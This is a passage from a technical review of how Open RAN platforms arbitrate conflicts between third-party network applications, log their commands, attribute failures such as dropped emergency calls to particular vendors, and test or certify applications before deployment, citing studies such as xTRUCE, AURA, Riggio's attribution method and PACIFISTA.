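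Xia and colleagues prove that every action stays within the upper two layers, whatever the xApps propose. The proof assumes that a safe fallback action always exists. If a storm disables half the base stations and the network can no longer serve all protected users, that assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. The arbiter also treats interference between cells as unchanged since its last measurement. The guarantee covers only what the operator has written into its rules, so a caller who is not on the protected list is not guaranteed a minimum speed.

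The test results were consistent with the proof. In simulations with four cells and 20 users, at least one protected user fell below the minimum speed in 30 to 86 percent of rounds when proposals went straight to the network, but in none with xTRUCE. However, the researchers had excluded simulated networks that physically could not deliver the minimum. On a real radio link with one cell and four modems, 10.7 percent of the arbiter's calculations missed the tenth-of-a-second deadline, and in those cases the system used an action it had already checked. Priorities mattered less than the minimum speeds. When the researchers overloaded the network and gave all targets equal priority, protected users fell short of their target by only about 0.1 megabits per second.

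*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) presents AURA, which handles conflicts between rApps. The two agents in the experiment followed simple fixed rules. One gave a protected slice more capacity whenever the slice's data arrived late. The other saved energy by lowering the cell's total capacity whenever some of it stood idle. Both reacted to measurements several seconds old, so they kept overcorrecting for each other. AURA admits a change only if it passes three checks: the slices' quotas fit within the total, nobody has changed the same setting in the past eight seconds, and the change is large enough to matter. When proposals conflict, AURA puts those that restore a promised service level first, then those that raise speed, then those that save energy.

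Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prove that the network settles at a workable point if the waiting time is longer than the delay before an agent can see the effect of the last change. They do not claim that this point is a good one, and the results in the table show why that matters. The table gives the share of measurements that missed the target in five runs of each set-up on a real software base station with simulated radio.

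| Set-up | Protected slice: data late | Other slice: too slow |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Service-level agent alone | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 92.9% | 0.3% |

AURA almost eliminated slow connections on the second slice and cut the swings in total capacity by more than 90 percent, but the cell did about as well or better on both measures with no agents at all. The service-level agent slowed the second slice even more when it ran alone, so conflict between agents cannot be the main cause of the slow connections. The protected slice, whose proposals had top priority, did worst under AURA. The researchers blame the high figures for that slice mostly on noise in the simulated radio, and they could not fully explain the remaining difference.

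AURA also relies on agents to declare each proposal's priority class and its effect on the network, so an operator would have to stop vendors from labelling every proposal as urgent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing declared effects with observed ones and isolating agents whose declarations are wrong.

### Why language models stay in the slow layer

An xApp's control loop has to finish within a second, but a large language model can easily take longer to write one answer. *ORION* (Machado, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the model only in the management layer. An operator's employee describes the required service in plain language, and the model turns the description into a structured request. Software checks the request's format, an rApp converts it into a policy, and an ordinary xApp enforces the resulting capacity quotas. The fast part of this chain takes milliseconds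 because it never waits for the model. xTRUCE allows language models inside xApps, but its arbiter uses their latest valid proposals instead of waiting for new ones.

Keeping the model out of the fast loop solves the speed problem, but the model can still make mistakes. In a test with 100 requests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced a valid policy every time but identified the type of service correctly in only 99 and 96 percent of cases, respectively. A format check would not catch the few valid policies written for the wrong type of service. The xApp would then enforce the mistake in every control cycle until somebody noticed.

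Machado and colleagues adopt two roles from existing standards. An intent owner states the goals and can change or withdraw them. An intent handler turns the goals into policies and arbitrates between competing ones. This division makes it easier to hold the owner responsible for a bad goal and the handler for a bad translation, but if the owner's wording was ambiguous, each can blame the other.

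Language models can also choose which applications run together. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, use one agent to select xApps for each new request and another to diagnose the cause if a KPI later misses its target. They tested the system on ten cases with 17 xApps. Their formula requires the system to keep every running service within its targets and to reject any new request that would prevent this, so existing customers take precedence over new ones. This rule is sensible for many networks, but it would turn away a hospital's new request if an existing entertainment service needed the capacity.

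### What O-RAN specifications fix and leave open

The specifications require very little of an arbiter. They place conflict mitigation in the near-real-time RIC and define the three types of conflict. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has also published technical reports on conflicts, but these do not bind vendors. One from October 2024 covers conflicts between xApps, and another from June 2025 covers conflicts between policies on the A1 interface. Wadud and colleagues also cite a 2025 report on conflicts over R1 services. Its version number is below 1, which suggests that it is a draft.

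Version 7 of the near-real-time RIC architecture specification, numbered TS 104 301 by the European standards body ETSI, includes a procedure called E2 Conflict Mitigation Assistance. The procedure gives platforms and xApps from different vendors a standard way to exchange messages about a conflict, but it does not settle whose request should prevail. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues classify the O-RAN ALLIANCE's treatment of detection and mitigation as procedural and mainly limited to conflicts inside one near-real-time RIC.

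Xia and colleagues list four things that the standards leave open: which limits an arbiter may never relax, how it should rank targets when it cannot meet them all, what it should do when time runs out, and what it should report back to the applications. After a failed emergency call, investigators would want to know all four. A platform vendor can comply with the specifications and still decide each one as it likes, so an operator that cares about these decisions has to specify them in its contract.

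### Who wrote the rules

University researchers developed most of these arbiters and chose the settings for their own tests. The designs differ in who would choose the settings in a commercial network.

| Design | Where the researchers worked | Who sets the priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict mitigation framework | Poznan University of Technology | Left open; the researchers chose them in the tests |
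| Nash, Eisenberg–Gale and QACM | University College Dublin | Equal by default, or the operator sets weights |
| ACCoRD | Poznan and Luleå universities of technology | The operator weights the harms; training does the rest |
| TACIT | Not given in the survey | Past results, through each rApp's reputation |
| xTRUCE | Virginia Tech and University of Georgia | The operator |
| AURA | Worcester Polytechnic Institute | The designers, as a fixed order |

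xTRUCE makes it easiest to say who answers for a decision. The operator sets the limits and the order of priority, no xApp can change them, and the certificate records what the arbiter gave up. If a protected user loses service although a safe action was available, the arbiter's author has to explain the fault. If the user was never on the protected list, the operator does. With ACCoRD the division is less clear, because the operator chooses how bad a blocked call is but not that the arbiter should reject every change to the offset. That policy came from the training, for which the arbiter's supplier and the operator may both have provided data.

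Weights can also come from a formula. In work on cognitive autonomous networks that Wadud and colleagues survey, Banerjee and colleagues first used weights in the bargaining and later calculated them from each function's influence on the result. They reported gains of up to 9.18 percent over unweighted bargaining. An operator that adopts such a formula has still chosen to let it rank the applications.

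In a commercial network, the platform vendor would usually supply the arbiter and its default settings. Many operators may never change those defaults, and a vendor could then argue that the operator had accepted them. The vendor may also have an interest in the outcome. Ericsson, for example, sells its own rApps on a platform that also hosts its competitors' products. If an arbiter on such a platform regularly favours the vendor's own applications, a competitor would need to see the rule and a record of the decisions to tell whether the cause is a sound technical rule or a commercial preference.

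## Can the cause of a failure be traced to one application?

An operator investigating dropped calls has to work backwards from a bad KPI to the commands that came before it. A complete log can show what each application requested and what the platform did with the request. It is harder to determine whether one of those commands caused the dropped calls. That is a statistical question, and most of the research on it relies on simulations.

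### What the log has to contain

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each request: application, cell, parameter, old value and new value | What each application tried to do |
| The arbiter's decision and the rule behind it | Whether the platform passed on, changed or blocked the request |
| The setting in force at the base station | Whether the change took effect |
| KPIs for each cell, with traffic and radio conditions | What happened to the service, and what else was going on |
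| Versions of the application, its model and the arbiter | Which software to rerun in a laboratory |
| The time of every entry, from one clock | The order of events |

The log should include rejected requests. If the load balancer had tried to restore the old offset and the arbiter had rejected the request, a log of only completed changes would not show the arbiter's part in the failure.

On the near-real-time RIC, a conflict mitigation function that receives every command can record most of the information needed to trace a failure. *rApp Observability* (Riggio, 2026) points out that the slower, non-real-time RIC has no single place to record it, because rApps send policies over A1 and configuration changes over O1. Riggio therefore adds a separate rApp with read-only access to watch the other rApps' calls to the platform. For each action, it records the time, the rApp, the type of action,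 the cells concerned and the parameter's old and new values. It also collects KPIs and timestamps them using the same clock.

Riggio's list of fields leaves out software versions. Versions matter most when a vendor sells its application as a service, because the model that made the decision may no longer exist after the next retraining. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) describes a system for dApps that keeps signatures, software inventories, version histories and incident records. But a version number doesn't prove that the running code was unaltered, and Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, found no concrete mechanism for checking this in the O-RAN specifications.

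### Why the last change may not be the cause

In the evening example, neither change alone would have dropped the calls. The energy saver acted last, so a log sorted by time makes it look like the cause. If the load balancer had acted last, an investigator using the same reasoning would have blamed the other vendor.

Sometimes neither application caused the failure, as when a crowd arrives a few seconds after a harmless change of setting. A change can also affect a different cell. When an energy saver switches off a carrier, the traffic moves to a neighbouring cell and that cell's KPIs get worse. If another rApp has just changed something there, it will seem to be the cause. Riggio's own method made this mistake in simulation.

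### Riggio's method step by step

1. **Find the change.** An algorithm looks for points at which a KPI's statistical behaviour shifts in a given cell. It works on values rescaled against the previous five minutes, so that a slow rise in traffic does not register as a sudden event.
2. **List the suspects.** The method keeps a shift only if some rApp acted on that cell in the preceding 60 seconds. If there was just one such action, it receives a confidence score of 1 and the procedure stops.
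3. **Test which rApps' actions help to predict the KPI.** For each suspect, the software fits two models. One predicts the KPI from its own past, and the other also uses the record of when the suspect acted. Both take the other rApps' actions into account. If the second model predicts significantly better, the rApp is said to "Granger-cause" the KPI, after the economist Clive Granger. The score g is 1 minus the p-value of the comparison.
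4. **Compare cells.** The software calculates how much the KPI changed between the 30 seconds before the action and the 30 seconds after it. It subtracts the change over the same period in a neighbouring cell that the action did not target and that had behaved most like the affected one. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Dividing its size by the KPI's normal variation, with a cap at 1, gives the score e.
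5. **Add timing.** The score d equals exp(−0.05t), where t is the number of seconds between the action and the shift. It is 0.61 after ten seconds and 0.22 after thirty.
6. **Rank the suspects.** The confidence score is the average (g + e + d)/3. If the top two suspects are less than 0.1 apart, the method reports the event as ambiguous and attributes it to both.

Suppose, with invented scores, that an energy saver acted 5 seconds before a shift and a load balancer acted 15 seconds before it. The energy saver has a timing score of 0.78, g = 0.95 and e = 0.70, which average 0.81. The load balancer has a timing score of 0.47, g = 0.98 and e = 0.80, which average 0.75. The averages differ by only 0.06, so the method attributes the shift to both applications.

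A score of 1 in step 2 means only that no other rApp acted on the cell in the previous minute, and the real cause could still be a crowd. Riggio suggests adding a minimum level of confidence in future, so that the method could reject every suspect. In step 3, a p-value of 0.05 means that an improvement in prediction this large would be rare if the rApp's actions had no predictive value, not that the rApp is 95 percent likely to be the cause.

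### How often it finds the right application

Riggio tested the method on a simulated network of 21 cells and 200 phones. A load balancer, an energy saver and a handover tuner ran as rApps on an open-source controller. Each simulated hour contained 60 actions, and Riggio ran each scenario ten times. Because the simulator traced the effect of every action, Riggio knew the true cause of each failure.

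| How the rApps acted | Right rApp ranked first |
|---|---|
| One at a time, at least 90 seconds apart | 97% |
| At the same time, in different cells | 94% |
| At the same time, in the same cells | 71% |

The last row matters most for the conflicts in this field. Timing alone found the right rApp in only 52 percent of those cases, the prediction test in 58 percent and the comparison of cells in 65 percent, so combining them helps. The right rApp was among the top two in 91 percent of cases, but picking two of the three rApps at random would include it two times out of three. The method flagged 24 percent of these events as ambiguous, and in 89 percent of those, the true cause was among the rApps that shared the attribution.

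The result also depends on how far back the method searches. With a 5-second window, accuracy in the hardest scenario fell to 48 percent because many effects had not yet appeared. With windows longer than 90 seconds, more than 15 percent of attributions were to an rApp that had not caused the change.

A bigger limitation is that the test's answer key attributed every shift to either one rApp or an outside cause. The test therefore measured how well the method finds a single cause, and had no category for a failure that needed two applications. Riggio accepts that nobody can separate simultaneous actions on the same cells without further information, such as a causal model of the parameters. The method also stops at the most recent cause. If one rApp's change leads to a harmful change by a second rApp, the method will tend to identify the second.

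### Dividing the harm between two vendors

Suppose that vendor A's energy saver and vendor B's load balancer both act on a group of cells. The share of dropped calls there rises from 1.0 to 2.2 percent. In similar cells where neither acted, it rises from 1.0 to 1.4 percent over the same period, perhaps because of the weather. The difference-in-differences estimate of their joint effect is

(2.2 − 1.0) − (1.4 − 1.0) = 0.8 percentage points.

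This assumes that without the applications both groups would have seen the same rise. It also assumes that the applications did not affect the comparison cells, which is doubtful if those cells are neighbours, as in Riggio's method. If displaced traffic caused half of the comparison cells' 0.4-point rise, the background rise was 0.2 points and the true effect was 1.0 points.

Now suppose the operator also knows that A alone would have added 0.1 points and B alone 0.2. The remaining 0.5 points come only from the combination. Game theorists often divide such a joint result with the Shapley value, which is the average amount each participant adds when participants join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

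| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B first, then A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The shares add up to 0.8, and each vendor gets its own effect plus half of the 0.5 points from the combination. The method splits those 0.5 points equally because of a symmetry rule, and nothing in the network's data requires an equal split. An operator could instead divide the whole 0.8 in proportion to what each application does alone, which would give A 0.27 and B 0.53. It could also calculate how much harm would disappear if one application were absent, which is 0.6 points for A and 0.7 for B. Together, these exceed the total harm.

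None of these figures measures fault. The Shapley split would still be 0.35 and 0.45 if vendor A had warned the operator in writing not to run its product alongside a load balancer, or if vendor B had hidden a known defect. The split also covers only the participants the analyst listed. The platform vendor and the operator have a share of zero because the analyst left them out, even though the arbiter let both commands through. Two vendors might still agree by contract to share costs by Shapley value, since it is predictable and treats them alike.

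### What would one application have done alone?

The example gives the figures 0.1 and 0.2. When both applications run on a live network, the operator observes only their joint result and has to estimate the rest.

One approach is to learn how each parameter normally affects each KPI. In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict KPIs from four parameters, including transmit power and bandwidth. They used SHAP, a technique based on Shapley values, to score how much each parameter contributed to the model's predictions. Parameters with high scores for the same KPI are candidates for a conflict. Because SHAP explains predictions, its scores reflect correlations in the data, as the researchers stress. They therefore also drew a graph of presumed causes. They estimated how much a KPI changes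 on average when one parameter rises by one unit, and how this effect varies with the state of the network.

Their data came from 1,000 episodes of a simulation with one base station and one phone. Power had such a strong effect that bandwidth seemed to have almost no influence on throughput, which the researchers call counterintuitive. They also used the SHAP scores to draw the causal graph, so the causal analysis would miss any link that the scores missed. The simulation chose the settings at random, which makes causes much easier to find. Real applications change settings in response to traffic, which also affects the KPIs. The method may help an operator predict which parameters will clash, but it would not show what happened on a particular evening.

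*What If We Had Used a Different App?* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates the KPIs that another application would have produced under the same conditions as a particular event. The method needs a log of those conditions, the application that ran and the resulting KPIs. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) gives the example of an operator asking whether a different scheduling algorithm would have left a shorter queue during the last hour's traffic surge.

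The method takes past cases in which the alternative application ran and trains a model to predict a range for each KPI. It then checks the ranges against cases held back from training and widens them until they cover the true values often enough, say 90 percent of the time. The difficulty is that the alternative usually ran in different conditions, because the controller had reasons to choose it. Hou and colleagues correct for this by giving each past case the weight

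w = (probability of choosing the actual application) / (probability of choosing the alternative),

with both probabilities calculated for the conditions of that case. If the controller chooses the actual application 80 percent of the time in heavy traffic and the alternative 20 percent, a heavy-traffic case has a weight of 4. If the percentages are reversed in light traffic, a light-traffic case has a weight of ¼. Cases that resemble the event under investigation therefore count for more.

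The ranges provably contain the true KPIs at the promised rate on average over many cases, though any single range can be wrong. The method was tested on a 5G emulator and a simulated radio link. The guarantee requires the log to contain everything that influenced the choice of application. It fails if, for example, an engineer switched applications after hearing about a concert and the log doesn't mention the concert. Measurement errors also weaken the guarantee. If they are random and equally likely in either direction, a 10 percent failure rate could rise to 20 percent.

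To apply this method to vendors A and B, the operator could treat "A and B together" as one option and "A alone" as another, since the method allows combinations of applications. It would then need logs from comparable evenings when only A ran. An operator that always runs both has no such logs, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. The method also assumes that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on which application runs in another, which is doubtful when neighbouring cells exchange traffic and interfere with each other.

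### Locating the fault on real equipment

The strongest results on physical equipment come from *C-RE-ACT* (Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026). It addresses the somewhat different problem of helping an operator's staff decide where to start looking when service gets worse. The team built a system for this and ran 280 attacks on a testbed with real radio hardware and two phones. Each attack delayed or discarded packets on one of four interfaces, including A1 and E2.

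The system compares measurements from before and during the incident. A set of neural networks learns a graph of which metrics seem to influence which others, with the incident as an extra node. The system then ranks the metrics by how closely they connect to the incident, and a language model writes a report. The metric that the attack had directly changed ranked first in 90 percent of incidents and in the top three in 97 percent. It fell outside the top three in nine incidents, and in all of them the attack had discarded only 7 to 23 packets. The report identified the right interface in 96 percent of incidents. A full analysis took about two and a half minutes.

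The links further along the chain are less reliable. When the researchers repeated the same type of attack, the resulting graphs typically shared only half their links, so they advise staff to treat links between metrics as plausible paths, not established causes. They also checked the claims in each report against the underlying graph and ranking. Only 64 percent of the reports passed every check, and most failures were due to errors about which interfaces and components the incident had affected.

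C-RE-ACT identifies a metric and an interface, but not an application. In the evening example, the energy saver's command would travel over E2 without delay or loss, so E2 would look healthy even though the command was harmful. The tests ran one attack at a time and included no ordinary faults, such as congestion or a wrong setting. Salvat Lozano and colleagues note that operators typically monitor KPIs over periods of several minutes. Riggio's simulated cells reported every second, and his 60-second window would be of little use with one reading every five minutes.

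### Records that nobody can quietly change

A log is weaker evidence in a dispute if one of the parties could have edited it. Wadud and colleagues' survey describes ORACLE, a shared ledger that Armstrong and colleagues proposed for decisions about rApps. Each proposed change is recorded in the ledger with its predicted effect on KPIs. A smart contract, which is a program stored in the ledger, applies a published rule to accept or reject the proposal. A later entry links the decision to the observed outcome.

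The prototype had four validators, the computers that must agree on each entry. It processed 932 decisions from 257 simulated conflicts and took 15.4 seconds per decision on average. An rApp that reviews its policy once an hour can wait that long. An xApp that acts every half second would make about 30 more decisions in that time, so a platform would have to let xApps act first and add the record afterwards.

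Such a ledger can prove that an entry existed when a decision was made, that nobody has changed it since, and that the recorded decision follows from applying the published rule to the recorded proposals. This would help a competitor who suspects that a platform vendor's arbiter favours the vendor's own rApps. But the ledger preserves false predictions as well as true ones, and Wadud and colleagues note that ORACLE neither detects conflicts nor guarantees accurate predictions. The ledger also cannot show that the log is complete, because a command that bypassed it leaves no entry, or that a decision caused the outcome recorded next to it.

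The protection also depends on who runs the validators. According to *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026), a jointly maintained audit trail reduces the risk that someone silently changes a log held in one place, but collusion, majority control and errors in smart contracts remain risks. If the platform vendor ran all four validators, the other parties would still have to trust it.

### The missing experiment

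None of the 106 papers that Wadud and colleagues reviewed takes an implicit conflict on a physical RIC through all the steps of detecting an unrecorded side effect, tracing it to its cause, applying a fix and verifying that the network recovers. The survey lists only five O-RAN papers under verification and attribution. Four rely on simulation, and the fifth proposes linking KPI faults to past xApp actions but does not build or test the idea.

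Santos (2025) explains in *O-RAN Forensics* that the unrecorded links between parameters and KPIs can also change with the situation. His group trained a neural network to reconstruct these links. Under its best settings, the network detected every indirect and implicit conflict, but the data was artificial and covered seven parameters and four KPIs. Limitations in current radio software have delayed the group's plans to validate the method on a real deployment.

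The last two steps, fixing and verifying, would also improve the evidence about causes. Reversing one change and watching the KPI recover is more convincing than analysing old logs, but the result can still mislead when two applications are involved. In the invented example, switching off A would cut the extra dropped calls from 0.8 points to 0.2, and switching off B would cut them to 0.1. An operator that tried only one of these would conclude that it had found the sole cause. It would have to test both separately, and each test could expose customers to more dropped calls.

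### What the evidence can support in a dispute

The request log is the strongest evidence. It can show that a vendor's application sent no commands to the cells involved, which clears the vendor unless the complaint is that the application failed to act. Together with the arbiter's decisions, it can also show that the platform passed on a command that the operator's rules should have blocked.

A ranking like Riggio's is a good reason to suspend an application or demand an explanation from its vendor. It would be weak as the only proof of causation, since the top-ranked application was not the cause in 29 percent of the hardest simulated cases. A vendor could fairly ask how accurate the method is on the operator's own network, and nobody has yet published results from a live network.

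A comparison between groups of cells can support a claim that the applications made the service worse overall, but it is much weaker evidence about any one caller. In the example, 2.2 percent of calls dropped, and 1.4 percent would have dropped anyway. The chance that the applications caused any particular dropped call is therefore 0.8/2.2, or about 36 percent. If a court must decide whether the applications more likely than not caused a failed emergency call, this figure is too low by itself, unless the law allows the court to presume causation.

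Records for the individual phone could change that. If they show signal levels like those in the evening example, an engineer can work out that the call would have survived if either the power cut or the change of offset had not happened. In that case, both vendors' applications were necessary for the failure, and so was the platform's decision to let both commands through.

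## What do tests and certificates prove before deployment?

Before vendor A's energy saver can change any cell's power, the operator has to let it onto the RIC. This process, called onboarding, produces signatures, test reports and sometimes certificates. After a failed emergency call, each company is likely to present the ones that help its case. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one application at a time, but in the evening example it took two applications to drop the call.

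### Onboarding step by step

In its yearly security update, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) lists its main requirements for applications. Together with its rules on machine learning, they give roughly this sequence:

1. The vendor packages the application with a manifest, a file that lists the data it needs and the parameters it controls. The vendor signs the package and adds an inventory of the software components inside it.
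2. The operator's management system checks the signature.
3. The platform registers the application and gives it an identity, which the application has to prove whenever it connects.
4. The platform grants permissions, which should cover only what the application needs for its job. The energy saver might get the right to change transmit power in certain cells but not to touch handover settings.
5. If the application contains a machine-learning model, the vendor has to train and validate it offline before it acts on a live network. The security rules add protection against tampered training data.
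6. The operator runs an acceptance test and decides whether to deploy.

A valid signature proves who signed the package and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the product is good. Offline validation gives some evidence of quality, but only under the conditions the vendor chose. Vendor A's tests kept the cell individual offset at one value, so they could not have revealed the clash with the load balancer.

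Sources disagree about whether vendors have to sign their rApps. Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, writes that the specifications do not make signing mandatory. The ALLIANCE's update lists both the vendor's signature and the management system's check as mandatory, and Alimohammadi and colleagues found tests for both in the 2026 security test specification. Both therefore seem to be required, though an operator would still have to find out whether its own platform enforces them. Riggio also writes that the specifications do not fix how deeply anyone must examine an rApp, and this claim is better supported. An operator can comply with the specifications by checking the package's description and running a basic functional test.

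### What the xApp Store could not check

In *The xApp Store* (2025), Rodgers and Harvey, computer scientists at the University of Glasgow, tried to automate much of this process. They wanted a store for xApps similar to the app stores for phones. A vendor would submit an xApp, the store would test it, and operators could then install it. As far as they know, nobody had built one before.

In the proposed design, each manifest would state the xApp's author and version, the controllers it works with, the computing resources it needs, the messages it exchanges and its security settings. The prototype used a simpler file that already came with some open-source xApps. After checking this file, the store installed the xApp on a test controller connected to a simulated 5G network and compared the xApp's behaviour with the file.

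The store's tests on simulated base stations worked for xApps that only read measurements. But gaps in the available E2 software kept the simulated base stations from carrying out commands, so the store could not fully test functions such as moving phones between cells. An energy-saving xApp could have passed without ever lowering a cell's power.

Rodgers and Harvey also found that many xApps skip the platform's message system and use the E2 interface directly because it is faster. They tried to capture this traffic with a network-monitoring tool but observed nothing meaningful. After deployment, an arbiter cannot block a command that never passes through the platform, and the platform's log may not contain it.

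The team tried four open-source controllers but tested xApps on only one, because the xApps it had were written for that controller. It knew of no standard benchmarks for xApps. These are the limits of a small academic prototype, and a platform vendor with real base stations could test commands. But even with better equipment, the design would still examine each xApp separately.

### Intact code can still behave badly

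A test result applies to the software that the laboratory tested. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose runtime attestation to show that a RIC still runs the same software months later. The platform keeps a trusted copy of the xApp's code and periodically sends the running xApp a new number. A small agent inside the xApp combines this number with the code in memory to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The platform does the same calculation on its own copy and compares the results. Because the number is new each time, the xApp can't pass the check by resending an old hash.

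The researchers tested the method on a 10-megabyte xApp with four hash functions. Checks took less than 40 milliseconds on average, short enough to run periodically on a controller whose loops last up to a second. They did not test the method with many xApps at once or on a heavily loaded network.

The prototype detected modified code and newly inserted code. It did not detect changes elsewhere in memory, because it skips areas whose contents may change legitimately. This leaves a large gap for machine learning, because the numbers that make up a trained model are normally data, not executable code. An xApp could therefore pass the check with a different model from the one the operator approved.

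Even a check that covered the model would prove only that it was the approved one. In the evening example, both vendors' applications would pass, because both were running what the operator had installed. The result would still be useful in a dispute, because it would stop vendor A from blaming tampering with its code and the operator from suggesting that vendor A had secretly replaced it.

Riggio reaches a related conclusion about rApps. The analysis covers four threats: harmful software from a vendor's supply chain, manipulation of the policies sent over A1, leaks of network data, and intrusions that spread from one rApp to others on the same platform. In most of these cases, the rApp uses access that the operator has granted. A policy can have the right format, stay within its permitted range and still make service worse for some customers. The operator's staff may then blame growing traffic.

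Even when the vendor is honest, an operator in a hurry may give an rApp access to far more data than its job requires. Monitoring is unlikely to flag authorised access, so the operator has to narrow the permissions before the rApp starts work. An intruder who later takes over the rApp gains all its permissions. The vendor may have to answer for the security flaw, but the operator would have to explain why the rApp could reach so much data.

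The *Quad Open RAN Security Report*, named after the partnership between Australia, India, Japan and the US, rated the risk from rApps as medium because they mainly optimise the network. Riggio argues for a higher rating, partly because a harmful policy can cause the platform's own models to produce poor settings that remain after the policy ends, and partly because network data can reveal people's movements. The argument is plausible, but Riggio found no publicly recorded rApp vulnerabilities involving policy manipulation or data leaks. Riggio attributes this to a lack of research on the slower controller. Few networks have also run third-party rApps for long.

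### How PACIFISTA compares applications

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), developed at Northeastern University with Deutsche Telekom, estimates before deployment how badly two applications will conflict, without running them together. It starts by running each application alone in a sandbox, an isolated test network that may be simulated or physical. It repeats the run under different operating conditions, varying factors such as the number of phones, their movements and their traffic.

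Each run produces a profile, which records a function F(x) for every parameter and KPI. F(x) is the share of measurements at or below x. If an energy saver gave a group of users ten blocks of radio capacity or fewer in 70 percent of measurements, F(10) = 0.7. The researchers collected at least 3,000 measurements per xApp for each network slice. In the case they examined, a profile based on about 3,000 measurements differed by less than 0.02 from one based on more than 60,000.

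Next, the software draws a conflict graph. Arrows run from each application to the parameters it controls, as listed in the vendor's manifest, and from each parameter to the KPIs and other parameters it affects. Two applications conflict directly if their arrows meet at a parameter, and may conflict if their arrows meet only at a KPI. In the evening example, the arrows from the neighbour's power and from the offset would both lead to dropped calls. But someone has to draw the arrows from the parameters, or an algorithm has to learn them from data, so the graph omits any dependency that hasn't been recorded.

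To measure how severe a conflict is, PACIFISTA calculates how far apart the two applications' profiles are. It uses two distances:

- Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance: max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|
- Area distance: √((1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx), where L is the width of the range of values

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an energy saver always gives a slice 10 of 50 blocks and another application always gives it 20. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1, its maximum, and would stay there if the other application gave 40. The area distance would rise from √(10/50) ≈ 0.45 to √(30/50) ≈ 0.77. The researchers therefore use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to detect conflicts and the area distance to measure how severe they are.

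The severity index combines the distances for the KPIs the operator cares about, for example by averaging them. For one pair of xApps in the study, the area distance was 0.29 for the amount of data waiting to be sent and 0.13 for throughput, so the index was 0.21. The operator sets a maximum tolerance and ranks the applications by importance. The software adds them to a list in that order, leaving out any application whose index with one already on the list exceeds the tolerance.

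### The measured losses

The researchers tested PACIFISTA on Colosseum, a radio network emulator at Northeastern that uses real radio hardware. They reproduced part of central Rome with one base station and six phones, divided into three slices. Five of the eight xApps were deliberately simple. Each set the slices' capacity every quarter of a second to random values around its own fixed averages. The other three were trained with reinforcement learning and shared the same goal, and their conflicts were mostly minor.

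The table shows results for the mobile broadband slice, with xApp 1 as the baseline.

| xApp paired with xApp 1 | Severity index | Change in capacity | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| xApp 2 | 0.21 | −8.6% | −16.4% |
| xApp 5 | 0.59 | −25.9% | −31.8% |

Brach del Prever and colleagues are not entirely clear about what these percentages measure. They describe them in one place as the effect of running two xApps at the same time and elsewhere as a difference between what the two xApps allocate. In another of their experiments, which is easier to interpret, an energy saver ran together with an application that maximises throughput. Throughput was about half of what the second application achieved alone, yet the cell used more capacity than with the energy saver alone. The capacity setting kept swinging because each application undid the other's change.

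With a tolerance of 0.25, xApp 1 could run only alongside xApp 2. Raising the tolerance to 0.5 also allowed xApps 3 and 4 as partners. An operator could limit its losses in advance by setting the tolerance, but the result depends on which customers it counts. The comparison that showed a 16.4 percent loss for mobile broadband also showed 51 percent more capacity and 84 percent less data waiting for the low-delay slice.

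One published value looks wrong. The tables give xApps 4 and 5 a severity of 0.00 with each other, which would mean their results are identical, but their severities with xApp 1 differ (0.33 and 0.59). An operator who relied on the 0.00 would approve the pair at any tolerance.

A more basic problem is that the index compares what each application does alone. In the evening example, neither application causes dropped calls when it runs alone, so their profiles for dropped calls are identical and the distance between them is zero. The graph could still show the operator that both applications affect dropped calls, but the index would rate the conflict as harmless for that KPI.

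### Forecasting the combined result

The index also does not forecast how well the network will perform. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, from much of the same team, uses PACIFISTA's profiles to make such a forecast for direct conflicts. Since each command overwrites the one before, an application that sends commands more often controls the setting for more of the time. If application i sends a command every τᵢ seconds, it has the weight

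wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/τⱼ),

and the predicted profile is the weighted average Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(x). An energy saver that acts every 2 seconds has a weight of 5/6 against a throughput application that acts every 10 seconds. The researchers suggest correcting the weights if one application regularly acts just after the other, because the earlier command is then in force only briefly.

Tests on Colosseum with one base station and three phones covered three timing combinations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between predicted and measured throughput was between 0.08 and 0.17. The distance for the capacity setting reached 0.45 when the energy saver acted five times as often. The energy saver reduces capacity in small steps and keeps enough for current demand, so when it ran alongside the other application, it rarely reached the low values it had set when running alone.

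This is good evidence that profiles can forecast throughput for one simple pair of applications. The researchers caution that accuracy may fall when applications react strongly to each other. The forecast is also a weighted average of the two profiles, so it cannot contain a dropped call if neither profile does. A reassuring forecast from this method is therefore not a sound basis for approving the energy saver and the load balancer, which change different parameters.

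In *ZODIAC*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for the conditions under which two xApps would clash. They note that vendors rarely test their xApps together and that simulating every combination accurately takes substantial resources. Their software uses data from each xApp running alone to model how it acts and how the network responds. It then generates plausible starting conditions and traffic patterns, and searches for those in which the pair would clash most. It gives a lower score to scenarios for which its models give different predictions, because the predicted clash may be only a modelling error.

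In simulations, the rank correlation between predicted and true severity was about 0.48, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Other search methods reached at most 0.34. A correlation of 0.48 is too weak for approving a pair of applications, but a laboratory with time for 20 tests could use the predictions to choose better tests.

### Who certifies what

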